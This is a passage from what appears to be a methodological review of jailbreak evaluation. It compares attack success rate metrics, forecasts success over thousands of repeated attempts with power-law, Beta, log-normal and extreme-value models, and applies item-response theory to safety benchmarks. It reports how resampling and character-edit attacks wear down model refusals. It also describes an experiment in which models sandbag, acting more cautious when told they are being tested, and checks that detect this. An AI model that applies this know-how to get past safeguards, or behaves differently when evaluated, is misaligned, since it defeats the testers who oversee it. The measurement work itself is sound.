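| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the difference between the columns may come from the change in temperature, but most of it must come from the number of attempts.

### The case for each rate

The best argument for the per-attempt rate is that it predicts the total number of harmful answers. If 10,000 people each send one of the 100 requests, chosen at random, models A and B will both give about 200 harmful answers. This total doesn't depend on how p is spread across the requests, so a company that wants to know how much harm ordinary use will cause needs only the average of p, weighted by how often people make each request. The weighting matters because if the two requests B is weak on were the most popular, B would give far more harmful answers than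 A.

This rate is also the easiest to estimate. One attempt per request is enough for an unbiased figure, and more requests make it more precise. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on reasoning tests, finds that any-success rates often rank models unreliably when each question gets only a few attempts. It recommends estimating the underlying probability of success instead, with an uncertainty interval. But greater precision would not help a tester worried about persistent attackers. A and B will still tie at 2% however many requests the tester adds, even though an attacker with 100 attempts at each request would get 87 answers from one and two from the other.

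CAISI argues for the any-success rate, reasoning that an attacker who can easily try again is more likely to succeed eventually. This is true of most jailbreaking, since an attacker often loses only a few seconds when the model refuses.

As k grows, ASR@k approaches 100% for any model whose every p is above zero, however small, so at a very large k it cannot separate good models from bad ones. In principle this applies to nearly every model. The temperature formula gives each token some probability, so no text is strictly impossible unless the decoder excludes unlikely tokens or a filter blocks the response. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of reasoning tests, where a very large k rewards lucky guesses, and recommends a k between 2 and 32.

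The results from Angell and colleagues suggest that the problem is real but often appears only at a very large k. After 10,000 attempts, the ASR was 99.5% for Llama 3.2 1B, too high to be informative, but still below 30% for Phi-4 and Olmo 3. For a security tester, the number of attempts an attacker could really make is also a better basis for choosing k than whether k separates the models. An ASR measured at an unrealistic k can be as misleading as one reported without k.

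A less familiar weakness of the any-success rate is that it assumes the attacker can recognise the successful response. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k measures the success of someone who can check every program against the tests. One version of Codex solved 77.5% of problems if any of 100 programs counted, but 44.5% when the researchers chose one program by how probable its text was under the model. Attackers can easily tell an answer from a refusal, but they may find it much harder to tell correct dangerous instructions from wrong ones, which could matter a great deal with dozens of candidates. For the attack by Huang and colleagues, using a scoring model to choose the response reduced the success rate only slightly in the rerun, but that model had the same kind of training as the judge.

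The judge can also mislabel a response, and each repeated attempt adds another chance of error. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), resending unchanged requests many times produced a success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% with a stricter judge, and about 42% after an informal manual review.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue for the all-success rate in *The Great Pretender*. They say that a jailbreak prompt that works consistently is strictly more dangerous than one that worked once by chance, and that ordinary success rates count the two as equal. The consistent prompt is more dangerous if everything else is the same, because it is easier to automate and someone who buys or copies it can use it without any skill.

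A low all-success rate is weak evidence of safety, though. Suppose a technique works nine times in ten on every request. Its all-success rate over ten attempts is only 35%, yet an attacker who can retry needs an average of 1.1 attempts per answer. As k grows, the rate falls towards the share of requests with p exactly equal to 1, so a request with a 99% chance of success eventually counts the same as one with no chance. The measure fits attackers who cannot retry or cannot tell when an attempt has failed, who are probably less common than attackers who can do both.

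Monteuuis and colleagues found that requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from variation in the judge's verdicts and not from the models refusing. The experiment did not measure how far the models' own randomness would lower the rate.

Using two of the rates together recovers some of the information that each one loses. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends comparing any-success with all-success, because a wide gap between them suggests that success depends heavily on chance. Model A has a wide gap and B has none. The any-success rate can also be plotted at several values of k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) does this for models trained to reason, because training can raise the single-attempt rate while lowering the any-success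 rate over 256 attempts.

A more direct approach is to show the spread of p itself. A 2025 paper on reasoning, also called *Beyond Pass@k*, proposes doing this with Cover@τ, the share of problems on which the chance of success is at least τ. Cover@τ for model A is 100% at any threshold up to 2% and zero above that, while for model B it is 2% at every threshold above zero. All three success rates can be calculated from the curve of Cover@τ against τ. The area under the curve is the per-attempt rate, while any-success depends mostly on its left end and all-success on its right.

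Low success probabilities are the hardest to measure, because ten attempts are usually too few to tell a request that succeeds 2% of the time from one that never succeeds.

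## Can success over thousands of attempts be predicted from a hundred?

Testing 100 requests 10,000 times each takes a million attempts, and a judge has to assess every response. Most testers would rather make 100 attempts per request and estimate the success rate for larger numbers of attempts from those results. But no unbiased estimate of ASR@k exists when k is larger than the number of attempts tested, so any such forecast requires an assumption about how p varies across requests. Researchers have tried several assumptions, and the resulting forecasts can be close at 1,000 attempts but differ at 10,000.

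### The first power-law forecasts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made an early forecast of this kind in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They sent 159 harmful requests to eight language models up to 10,000 times each, making small random changes to the characters every time, and stopped resending a request once it succeeded. By the end, 89% of the requests had succeeded on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After 100 attempts, 41% had succeeded on Claude.

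The results roughly followed the formula

−log(ASR@k) = a·k^(−b),

where a sets the starting level and b sets how quickly success grows. With a = 3 and b = 0.3, for example, the ASR is 5% after one attempt, 47% after 100, 69% after 1,000 and 83% after 10,000. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line, so Hughes and colleagues could fit a line to the early attempts and extend it.

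For text, forecasts from a line fitted to the first 1,000 attempts missed the attack success rate (ASR) at 10,000 attempts by an average of 4.4 percentage points. When similar tests with images and speech, which ran to 7,200 attempts, were included, the average miss was 4.6 points. The forecasts were consistently too low when the final ASR was high, and for GPT-4o the data curved slightly away from the line, toward faster success.

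Errors by the automated judge also distorted the end of some curves. Attempts at a request stopped once the judge marked one as successful, but people later rejected some of those verdicts. Those requests then counted as failures, even though they had not received all 10,000 attempts. As a result, success on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appeared to level off, though it may not have.

### Why an average of exponentials looks like a power law

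For a single request with a small probability p of success per attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is about e^(−pk), which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Under a power law, the share of requests with no successful attempt falls much more slowly. If that share is C·k^(−α), each tenfold increase in k multiplies it by 10^(−α).

The slow decline comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty. Suppose 60% of requests have p = 10%, 24% have p = 1%, 9.6% have p = 0.1%, and so on, with each group ten times harder than the one before and 40% as large.

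| Attempts per request | Share still unbroken |
|---|---|
| 10 | 58.5% |
| 100 | 23.8% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.8% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the unbroken share to about 40% of its previous value. Since 10^(−0.4) is about 0.4, the unbroken share follows a power law with α = 0.4, even though no single request does. After k attempts, nearly all requests with p well above 1/k have succeeded, and few of those with p well below 1/k have. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/k, so the curve at large k depends on how many requests have a very small p.

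When the ASR is high, the formula that Hughes and colleagues used becomes the same law, because −log(ASR) is close to 1 − ASR. At an ASR of 90%, −log(ASR) is 10.5% and 1 − ASR is 10%.

### The Beta model

Feng and colleagues built this idea into a statistical method, SABER, in January 2026. They assume p follows a Beta distribution across requests, with a density proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). α determines the density's shape near p = 0. When α is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches 0, so the set contains many very hard requests. The average of p is α/(α + β).

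To fit the distribution, a tester makes n attempts on each request and counts the successes, c. If p were known, the probability of that count would be proportional to p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c). As p is unknown, the method averages this expression over the Beta distribution. Multiplying it by the Beta density gives p^(c+α−1)·(1 − p)^(n−c+β−1), which has the form of another Beta density, so the average has a simple formula:

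B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β).

Here B(x, y) is the area under the curve p^(x−1)·(1 − p)^(y−1) between 0 and 1. The likelihood of the whole test is the product of these terms over all the requests, and a computer searches for the α and β that maximize it. Fitting a Beta distribution to the fractions c/n instead would treat each fraction as the exact value of p, which is a poor approximation when n is small.

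The share of unbroken requests follows from the same formula. With k attempts and no successes, it becomes B(α, k + β)/B(α, β). For large k this is close to a power law:

1 − ASR@k ≈ C·k^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to non-whole numbers. In the simplest case, where α = β = 1, every value of p is equally likely and the unbroken share is exactly 1/(k + 1).

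C depends on β as well as α, so an error in either would affect the forecast. Feng and colleagues remove C by dividing the law at k by the law at n, which gives what they call the anchored estimator:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/k)^α.

The forecast now starts from the tester's measured ASR and takes only α from the fitted distribution. Suppose ASR@100 is 70% and α is 0.4. The unbroken share is 30%, and each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40. That leaves 12% unbroken at 1,000 attempts and 4.8% at 10,000, so the forecast ASRs are about 88% and 95%.

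Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly with the number of attempts when α is small, although they write that it grows rapidly. An attacker with a 70% success rate at 100 attempts per request would need about 940 attempts per request to reach 95% if α were 0.8, about 8,800 if it were 0.4, and about 780,000 if it were 0.2.

Their results agree with the formula. Against GPT-4.1 mini, as scored by one of the two judges, an attack using strings generated by a trained model had an α of 0.16, and random character edits had an α of 0.37. The generated strings did better on a single attempt, but the character edits overtook them at 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the character edits had a success rate of 93%, compared with 75% for the generated strings.

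The power law applies to an attacker who wants an answer to one request. Feng and colleagues also consider an attacker who picks a new request at random for each attempt. Every attempt then has the average chance of success, and the chance that all of them fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. For the character edits, the fitted average is about 15%, so thirty attempts at random requests would succeed at least once 99% of the time, compared with about 65% for thirty attempts at a single random request.

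### How well the Beta model forecasts

Feng and colleagues tested the method on the 159 requests that Hughes and colleagues had used. They combined three attacks (character edits, generated strings, and rewriting by a reasoning model) with two target models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1,000. They then picked 100 of those attempts at random and made a forecast from them, repeating this five times.

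The anchored estimator was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the baseline, which calculates 1 − (1 − c/n)^k for each request and averages the results. The baseline does badly because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. A request with p = 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000.

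Some of the 12 forecasts were easy because the true ASR was close to 100%. Without the five combinations above 98%, the average error rises to 2.3 points for the anchored estimator and 17.2 for the baseline. The anchored estimator's largest miss was a forecast of 82.5% when the true ASR was 88.6%.

The method also worked with smaller tests. In one case, ten attempts per request gave a forecast of 93.05% for ASR@50, close to the true figure of 93.3%. Using 40 requests instead of 159 raised the average error at 1,000 attempts only from 1.7 to 2.9 points. In a simulation with the total fixed at 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. A tester who can find more requests may therefore do better by adding them than by repeating the old ones.

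Feng and colleagues can also estimate how many attempts it takes to reach a chosen ASR. They predicted from 200 attempts per request that three combinations would reach 95% ASR after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

The evidence for the Beta distribution is weaker than the evidence for the forecasts. The distribution passed a statistical check of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. In some of the others, too many requests had success rates close to 0 or 1. A Beta distribution assumes every request has some chance of success, so the forecast ASR approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction of requests never succeeds. If that fraction is 10%, the ASR levels off at 90%.

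Many requests can fail on all 100 attempts of a test. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen 2.5 7B protected by a defence that tells the model to assess each request before answering, and 78 of the 100 requests never succeeded. A longer test doesn't always settle whether p is zero or just very small. When Angell and colleagues sent plain requests to Olmo 3 7B 10,000 times each, 82% never succeeded.

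### Does the exponent stay the same?

A power law's exponent stays the same as the number of attempts grows. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponent for repeated jailbreak attempts keeps rising, so a line fitted to the first 100 attempts will mispredict success over 10,000.

Biroli's model comes from the physics of glassy materials, where a particle escapes from a trap when a random jolt carries it over a barrier. For a given request and wording, the success probability is

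p = e^(−a − h/T),

capped at 1. Here a is a barrier that belongs to the request, h is a further barrier that varies at random with the wording, and T is the temperature. If a = 2 and T = 1, a wording with h = 1 succeeds 5.0% of the time and one with h = 3 succeeds 0.7% of the time. Requests differ both in a and in how large h tends to be. Five numbers describe these differences: two averages, two spreads and a correlation.

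When Biroli averages over wordings, the logarithm of p is approximately normal across requests, so p is approximately log-normal. This distribution thins out near zero faster than any Beta distribution. If the median p is 1% and one standard deviation is a factor of ten, half of all requests have p below 1 in 100, 16% below 1 in 1,000, 2.3% below 1 in 10,000 and 0.13% below 1 in 100,000. Successive tenfold increases in k therefore leave roughly 32%, 14% and 6% of the share of requests still unbroken, whereas a Beta distribution would leave the same percentage each time.

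The measured exponent did rise. On Qwen 2.5 7B it was 0.33 at 30 attempts, 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. With a stricter judge the values were lower but also rose, from 0.13 to 0.65. A rising exponent would explain the pattern in earlier errors, because an exponent estimated from early attempts would be too low for later ones and the forecasts would underestimate success. Hughes and colleagues saw such underestimates when the final attack success rate was high, and Feng and colleagues say most of their remaining error is also underestimation.

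Biroli tested the forecasts on two small Qwen models with 400 harmful requests. Biroli fitted the forecasting model to 100 variants of each request, with 300 responses per variant, then checked the forecasts against a separate run of 10,000 variants with one response each. The figures below show the typical factor by which forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken were off between 100 and 10,000 attempts. A factor of 1.0 would be perfect.

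| Target and judge | Log-normal | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, lenient judge | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, strict judge | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, both judges must agree | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, lenient judge | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, strict judge | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, both judges must agree | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The log-normal model performed best in every comparison. It also outperformed the Beta model under the stricter labels when Biroli fitted both models to half of the requests and used them to forecast the other half.

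These results are compatible with the small errors that Feng and colleagues reported, because the two studies measure error differently. If 2% of requests are unbroken, a forecast of 1.9 times the true value gives 3.8%, so the predicted ASR is 96.2% instead of 98%. That error of under two percentage points may not matter for judging whether most requests will succeed, but it matters for estimating how many will hold out.

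Biroli's test is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about forecasting from few responses. The fit used 30,000 responses per request, three times as many as the run it predicted. Biroli made most of the variants by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires access to its weights. A smaller test with character edits gave a similar structure, but Biroli did not try paraphrases. The five language models in the study were all open and had 3 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the exponent drifts in the same way on frontier systems.

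### New wordings and repeated responses

The trap model separates an attacker's trying a new wording from asking for another response to the same wording. Because wordings differ in their chance of success, an attacker who changes the wording on every attempt achieves, on average, at least as much as one who makes the same number of attempts with a single wording.

Suppose half of the possible wordings of a request never work, and the other half work 20% of the time. If an attacker tries ten random wordings once each, every attempt has a 10% chance of success, so at least one succeeds 65% of the time. If the attacker instead picks one wording at random and sends it ten times, the chance of at least one success is only 45%, because half the time the wording never works. The gap is small when even the best wordings rarely work, and it grows with the number of responses per wording.

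Hughes and colleagues also found evidence that wordings differ in this way. They took prompts that had worked once and sent each another 100 times at temperature 1. The prompts worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or hardly ever.

In a separate comparison, 500 character-edited attempts got GPT-4o to comply with 56% of requests, about 22 times the share with 500 unedited repetitions. A tester therefore can't use the results of resending one prompt 100 times to predict the success of an attack that changes the prompt each time.

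### Does growth eventually become exponential?

A quite different forecast comes from Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. They report that the unbroken share follows a power law when the attacker simply repeats a request, but that it can shrink exponentially when the attacker adds strings found by automated search. Their formula for the unbroken share is

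C·k^(−ν)·e^(−μk),

where ν plays the same role as α. If μ = 0, the formula is an ordinary power law.

μ depends on the hardest requests. If some requests have p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the decline stays slow. If every request has at least some minimum chance of success, the decline eventually becomes exponential, because attempts at even the hardest requests succeed at a steady rate. Halder and colleagues interpret a strong attack as one that creates such a minimum. They saw the exponential pattern on Llama 3.2 3B, while a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law under attack.

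The difference greatly affects a forecast. In the earlier example, 30% of requests were unbroken after 100 attempts, and the power law with α = 0.4 predicted that 12% would be unbroken after 1,000. Adding an exponential term with μ = 0.01 would lower that prediction to about 0.0015%.

Biroli thinks the exponential pattern results from testing a limited number of requests. Any finite set has a hardest request. Once all the others have succeeded, the unbroken share depends on that request alone, and the chance that a single request remains unbroken falls exponentially. In a larger set, the hardest request would probably be harder, so the exponential decline would begin later.

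To check this, Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests. The smaller subsets deviated from the predicted curve after fewer attempts, as expected if the explanation is right. On Qwen 2.5 3B with the lenient judge, the hardest request had a p of about 0.9%, and the exponential pattern appeared within 1,000 attempts, but with the strict judge the pattern did not appear within 10,000.

Mistakes by the judge can produce the same pattern. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, every request seems to have a p of at least 1%, however safe the model is. Biroli found signs of this among the 20 hardest requests for Qwen 2.5 3B. Biroli was able to classify by hand 97 responses that only the lenient judge had flagged, and just 2 were harmful. The apparent minimum chance of success therefore came mostly from the judge's errors.

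Biroli's explanation fits the Qwen data well but has not been tested on the data that Halder and colleagues collected. Their attack strings came from a search that improves on earlier attempts, and Biroli says the trap model doesn't describe such attacks. An optimised string could raise p for every request in a set. Repeating their experiment with several times as many requests would help to settle the question. If the exponential decline still began at the same k, a real minimum in p would be the better explanation, provided that people had checked the judge's verdicts on the hardest requests.

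### From a test set to a whole deployment

A company preparing to release a model may test a thousand different queries and want to know the worst result among the next hundred thousand. Jones and colleagues forecast this from the tested queries most likely to produce a harmful response.

Jones and colleagues estimate p for each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

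For example, suppose that the top 1% of queries have p of at least 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have p of at least 1%. Between these two points, −log p (using natural logarithms) falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The method assumes that it falls by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a p of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

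Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their untuned base versions, generating 100,000 queries about each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability.

Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average miss was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, missed by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the ten-score method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

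For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model's token probabilities. This can measure a p far too small to observe by sampling, but it requires access that outside testers often lack, and it leaves out other harmful answers to the same query. The forecasting method also assumes that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test. Even if they do, the line is fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual queries can change its slope.

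### Where the data run out

Forecasts of ASR@k have a similar weakness at the other end of the distribution, among requests with p close to zero. A hundred attempts reveal almost nothing about how small those probabilities are. Suppose 30 requests in 100 are unbroken after 100 attempts. The same 30 runs of failures are consistent with very different futures:

| What is true of the 30 unbroken requests | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
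|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0 | 70% | 70% |
| They follow a power law with α = 0.4 | 88% | 95% |
| All have p = 0.1% | 88% | over 99.9% |

The last two cases are indistinguishable at 1,000 attempts, so a forecast that is accurate there may still be wrong at 10,000. The requests that succeeded provide some information about α, but only if a single distribution covers both them and the 30 that did not. (A request with no successes in 100 attempts could still have a p of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.) Confidence intervals around a forecast don't remove this problem. The interval Feng and colleagues give for the anchored estimator accounts for error in α but assumes the power law holds.

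Leaving out the unbroken requests makes the estimates worse. Biroli compared a fit that dropped requests with fewer than three successes against one that kept them as censored requests, for which the test gives only a lower limit on the number of attempts needed. On Llama 3.1 8B, dropping them roughly doubled the median p, from 6% to 13%. The hardest requests affect estimates of the average number of attempts per success even more, since under the Beta model that average is infinite when α is 1 or less.

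The models of repeated attempts also assume that attempts on the same request are independent, so they don't cover an attacker who learns from failures or a provider that blocks the account. Forecasts can fail too if the provider updates a filter between the test and the attack, because the measured p no longer applies.

Repeated attempts can lack independence without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their experiments had sent the same prompt to a model 100 times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The 100 responses were genuine but were in effect a single attempt, so they gave almost no information about what an attacker could achieve by trying again. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole set of experiments. They recommend counting the distinct responses to each request, although a low count can also mean that a filter is returning the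 same standard refusal every time.

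## Can a model's robustness be separated from the difficulty of the requests?

An attack success rate depends on both the model and the requests. If one model complies with 30% of attempts on a set of mild requests, and another with 5% on a set of extreme ones, the rates alone don't show which model is more robust. Schools have the same problem when comparing pupils who sat different exams. A standard solution is an item-response model, which estimates a level for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question, then uses both to predict the chance of each outcome.

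### One scale for models and requests

In a jailbreak test, the language model is the test-taker and each request is a question. A common version of the method, which Allan Birnbaum set out in the 1968 chapter *Some Latent Trait Models*, gives the chance that an attempt succeeds as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(v − b))).

Here v is the model's vulnerability, b is the request's resistance, and a measures how sharply the request separates vulnerable models from robust ones. p is 50% when v equals b. If a = 1, raising v by one unit multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by about 2.7. The Rasch model is a simpler version in which every request has the same a.

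Suppose b = 0 for all the mild requests, b = 3 for all the extreme ones, and a = 1 throughout. A 30% success rate on the mild requests then gives the first model v = −0.85, and a 5% success rate on the extreme requests gives the second v = 0.06. The second model is more vulnerable, and would comply on about 51% of attempts with the mild requests. To learn the values of b, a tester needs some overlap between the two tests, such as a few requests that both models received.

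The same scale yields both the per-attempt rate and ASR@k. If v − b = −3, p is 4.7%, and 20 independent attempts succeed at least once 62% of the time. If further safety training lowers v by 0.5, p falls to 2.9% and ASR@20 to 45%. The same improvement looks quite different on easier or harder requests:

| v − b before training | p before | p after | ASR@20 before | ASR@20 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
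| 0 | 50% | 38% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 2.9% | 62% | 45% |
| −7 | 0.09% | 0.06% | 1.8% | 1.1% |

In every row the odds of success per attempt fall by 39%. A tester who made 20 attempts at easy requests would see no progress at all. (The Beta model used for forecasting describes only how p is spread across requests for one model, without saying which requests are hard.)

### Repeated attempts

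The calculation treats c, the number of successes in n attempts at a request, as a binomial count with probability C(n, c)·p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c), where p comes from the formula above. With p = 4.7% and 20 attempts, for example, there is a 38% chance of no successes, a 38% chance of one and an 18% chance of two. A computer multiplies the probabilities of the observed counts across every pair of model and request, and searches for the values of v, b and a that make the product largest. Adding the same number to every v and every b leaves p unchanged, so the analyst also has to choose a zero point, for instance by making the models' levels average zero.

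Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, fitted a Rasch model to results from nine open models and 293 prompts built from harmful requests and jailbreak techniques. They tried each prompt 40 times on each model, which helps to separate chance from real exceptions to the Rasch model's predictions. If it predicts a 5% success rate and the only attempt succeeds, the tester may have been lucky. But if 20 of 40 attempts succeed, the tested model almost certainly has a weakness to that prompt that its general robustness does not explain.

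However, repeats cannot make up for a shortage of models. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out that asking the same model again reduces noise but does not add another test-taker, and that how precisely the difficulties are estimated depends mainly on the number of test-takers. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a paper on coding agents, cites a warning by Jiang and colleagues that 30 test-takers are too few to recover the properties of individual items well.

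### Adding the attack

Attack strength, s, can be a third factor, so that p depends on v − b + s. Educational testing has long used models of this kind. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses one, the many-facet Rasch model, to put online comments, survey questions and the people who rate the comments on a single scale. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a similar regression to jailbreak attempts, with terms for the model and the attack strategy and a separate adjustment for each prompt. These adjustments had a standard deviation of 1.92 units, so a prompt one standard deviation above the average had nearly seven times the average prompt's odds of success.

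*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports results that are hard to reconcile with the simplest version, in which an attack adds the same s for every request. Without attacks, the tested systems gave unsafe responses to 1.56% of prompts about violent crimes and 20.31% of prompts about sexual content. Under attack, all eleven categories of harm had rates between 14.78% and 22.66%. The rate for violent crimes rose by at least 2.4 units on the logistic scale. The same increase would have taken the rate for sexual content to about 74%. In at least one category, the rate fell by 2.64 percentage points. Averages over many prompts follow the formula only roughly, and an evaluator may miss harmful answers it cannot decode, but a single strength for all categories looks like a poor approximation.

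Different attacks may also work on different requests. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), an attack's best prompt template succeeded on 69% of requests to Mistral 7B, while at least one of three templates succeeded on 88%. Some of the extra 19 points would have come from having three tries instead of one. Running the best template three times per request would show how much the variety of templates added.

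An analyst can allow for such matches by giving each pairing of attack and model, or attack and request, its own adjustment. *Model or Scaffold?* does this for language models and the software that lets them act as agents, and formally tests whether the adjustments are needed. Adding these adjustments means estimating many more quantities from the same data.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

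*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest item-response study of AI safety tests to date. The researchers tested 192 language models on 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks measure refusal of harmful requests. The others cover refusal of harmless requests that look harmful, harm that depends on context, and truthfulness. The researchers counted the safe response as the correct one, so a higher level on their scales usually means lower vulnerability.

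They estimated a level for each model on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller set of underlying factors that could explain the correlations between the levels. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm".

Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, a similar set (a correlation of 0.89), but they tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests (a correlation of about −0.7). A model can therefore move along the strictness factor just by refusing more requests of every kind. Averaging the benchmarks would partly hide this, because gains on some would cancel losses on others.

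The exact number of factors is less certain than the need for more than one. A two-factor model did best on one statistical criterion, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only "at least two" as a firm conclusion. The contextual harm factor may partly reflect how the responses were scored, because the two benchmarks that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are also the only two scored by searching for set strings of text.

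Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used the fitted scales to audit individual models. In one experiment, a system prompt told a model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This is a simple form of sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently on a test than in ordinary use. Some versions applied the instruction to every item, and others only to the model's weakest category of harm or to prompts containing a trigger phrase.

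The first check, person-fit, measures how improbable a set of responses is for a model at the estimated level. A model that refuses requests most others answer, but answers requests most others refuse, gets a poor score. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, person-fit caught 28 of 31 runs where the model was cautious in one category and 29 of 30 with a trigger phrase. It caught only 11 of 31 runs where the model was cautious throughout, because a uniformly cautious model looks much like an ordinary model at a stricter level. A second check, which compared the model's level on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate, caught 84% of those uniformly cautious runs, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of runs of each type. All the models were following a plain instruction, and the experiment did not test a model trained to evade detection.

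A provider can also change a model while keeping its name. A 40-item test on at least one benchmark could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models. The other 41 pairs had similar levels but still differed on a median of 1,052 items. When the researchers collected 500 responses again from each of 16 hosted models, matching the responses item by item correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. In a separate comparison, one service's verdicts differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of the TruthfulQA items, far above the 2.0% expected from ordinary variation. Such a check would help a tester whose attempts are spread over several weeks, because p might change during that time.

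### One model many times, or many models once?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response from each model to each item for the main analysis, at temperature 0. They repeated items only to calibrate the audits. A hosted model's results typically differed between repeats on 2.8% of items in one refusal benchmark and on 25% in TruthfulQA, where the judge applies a cutoff to a measure of text similarity. One response per item cannot show whether a model would comply with a refused request one time in ten or never. The fitted curves still produce probabilities, but it is unclear what those probabilities represent.

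Test theory has had this ambiguity for decades. Holland (1990) distinguished a "stochastic subject" interpretation of the probability of a correct answer from one based on random sampling. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, give the example of John, an imaginary test-taker with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. On the first interpretation, John would answer correctly on 70% of repeated tries. On the second, 70% of people at John's level always answer correctly and 30% never do, so John's own result would not vary between tries. Birnbaum's chapter allows for both, since it defines the probability either over people or over people and repetitions.

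Both interpretations predict the same results when everyone answers once. The link between them is an assumption that does not follow from the rest of the theory, and Borsboom and colleagues say it can't be tested in people. A person would remember the question, so a fair repetition would require wiping their memory between tries. Researchers are still debating related questions, such as whether a similar family of models describes how individual students solve problems or only how groups behave, which Coates (2026) considers in *Are attributes in “true” diagnostic classification modelling studies theoretically distinct*.

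The test is simple with a language model because a new session has no memory of the last one. Takayama and Shimizu note that this makes approximately independent repetitions much easier to arrange than with people, though not automatic. Wang and colleagues made 40 attempts per pair, which directly measures the individual model's probability.

The same fitted probability can give an attacker very different chances of success over repeated attempts. Suppose the fitted curve gives p = 4.7% for models at some level. If each of those models complies independently on 4.7% of attempts, the attack success rate over 20 attempts (ASR@20) is 62%. If 4.7% of the models always comply and the rest never do, ASR@20 is still 4.7%, because repeating the request doesn't help.

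In Larsen's repeated tests, the verdict varied between seeds for some harmful requests but not for most, which suggests that real models fall in between. The uncertainty in a curve fitted to single responses is therefore partly disagreement between models. If we treat all of it as randomness within each model and put p into 1 − (1 − p)^k, we will tend to overstate ASR@k.

### Choosing the next request

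Testers can also use item-response models to estimate v with fewer attempts, by choosing the requests that give the most information about it. The information from one attempt is a²·p·(1 − p), which for a given a is greatest when p = 50%. A refusal adds little information if a model at the estimated level would almost certainly refuse the request. An adaptive test starts with a guess at v, tries the request that is most informative at that value, updates the estimate based on the response, and repeats.

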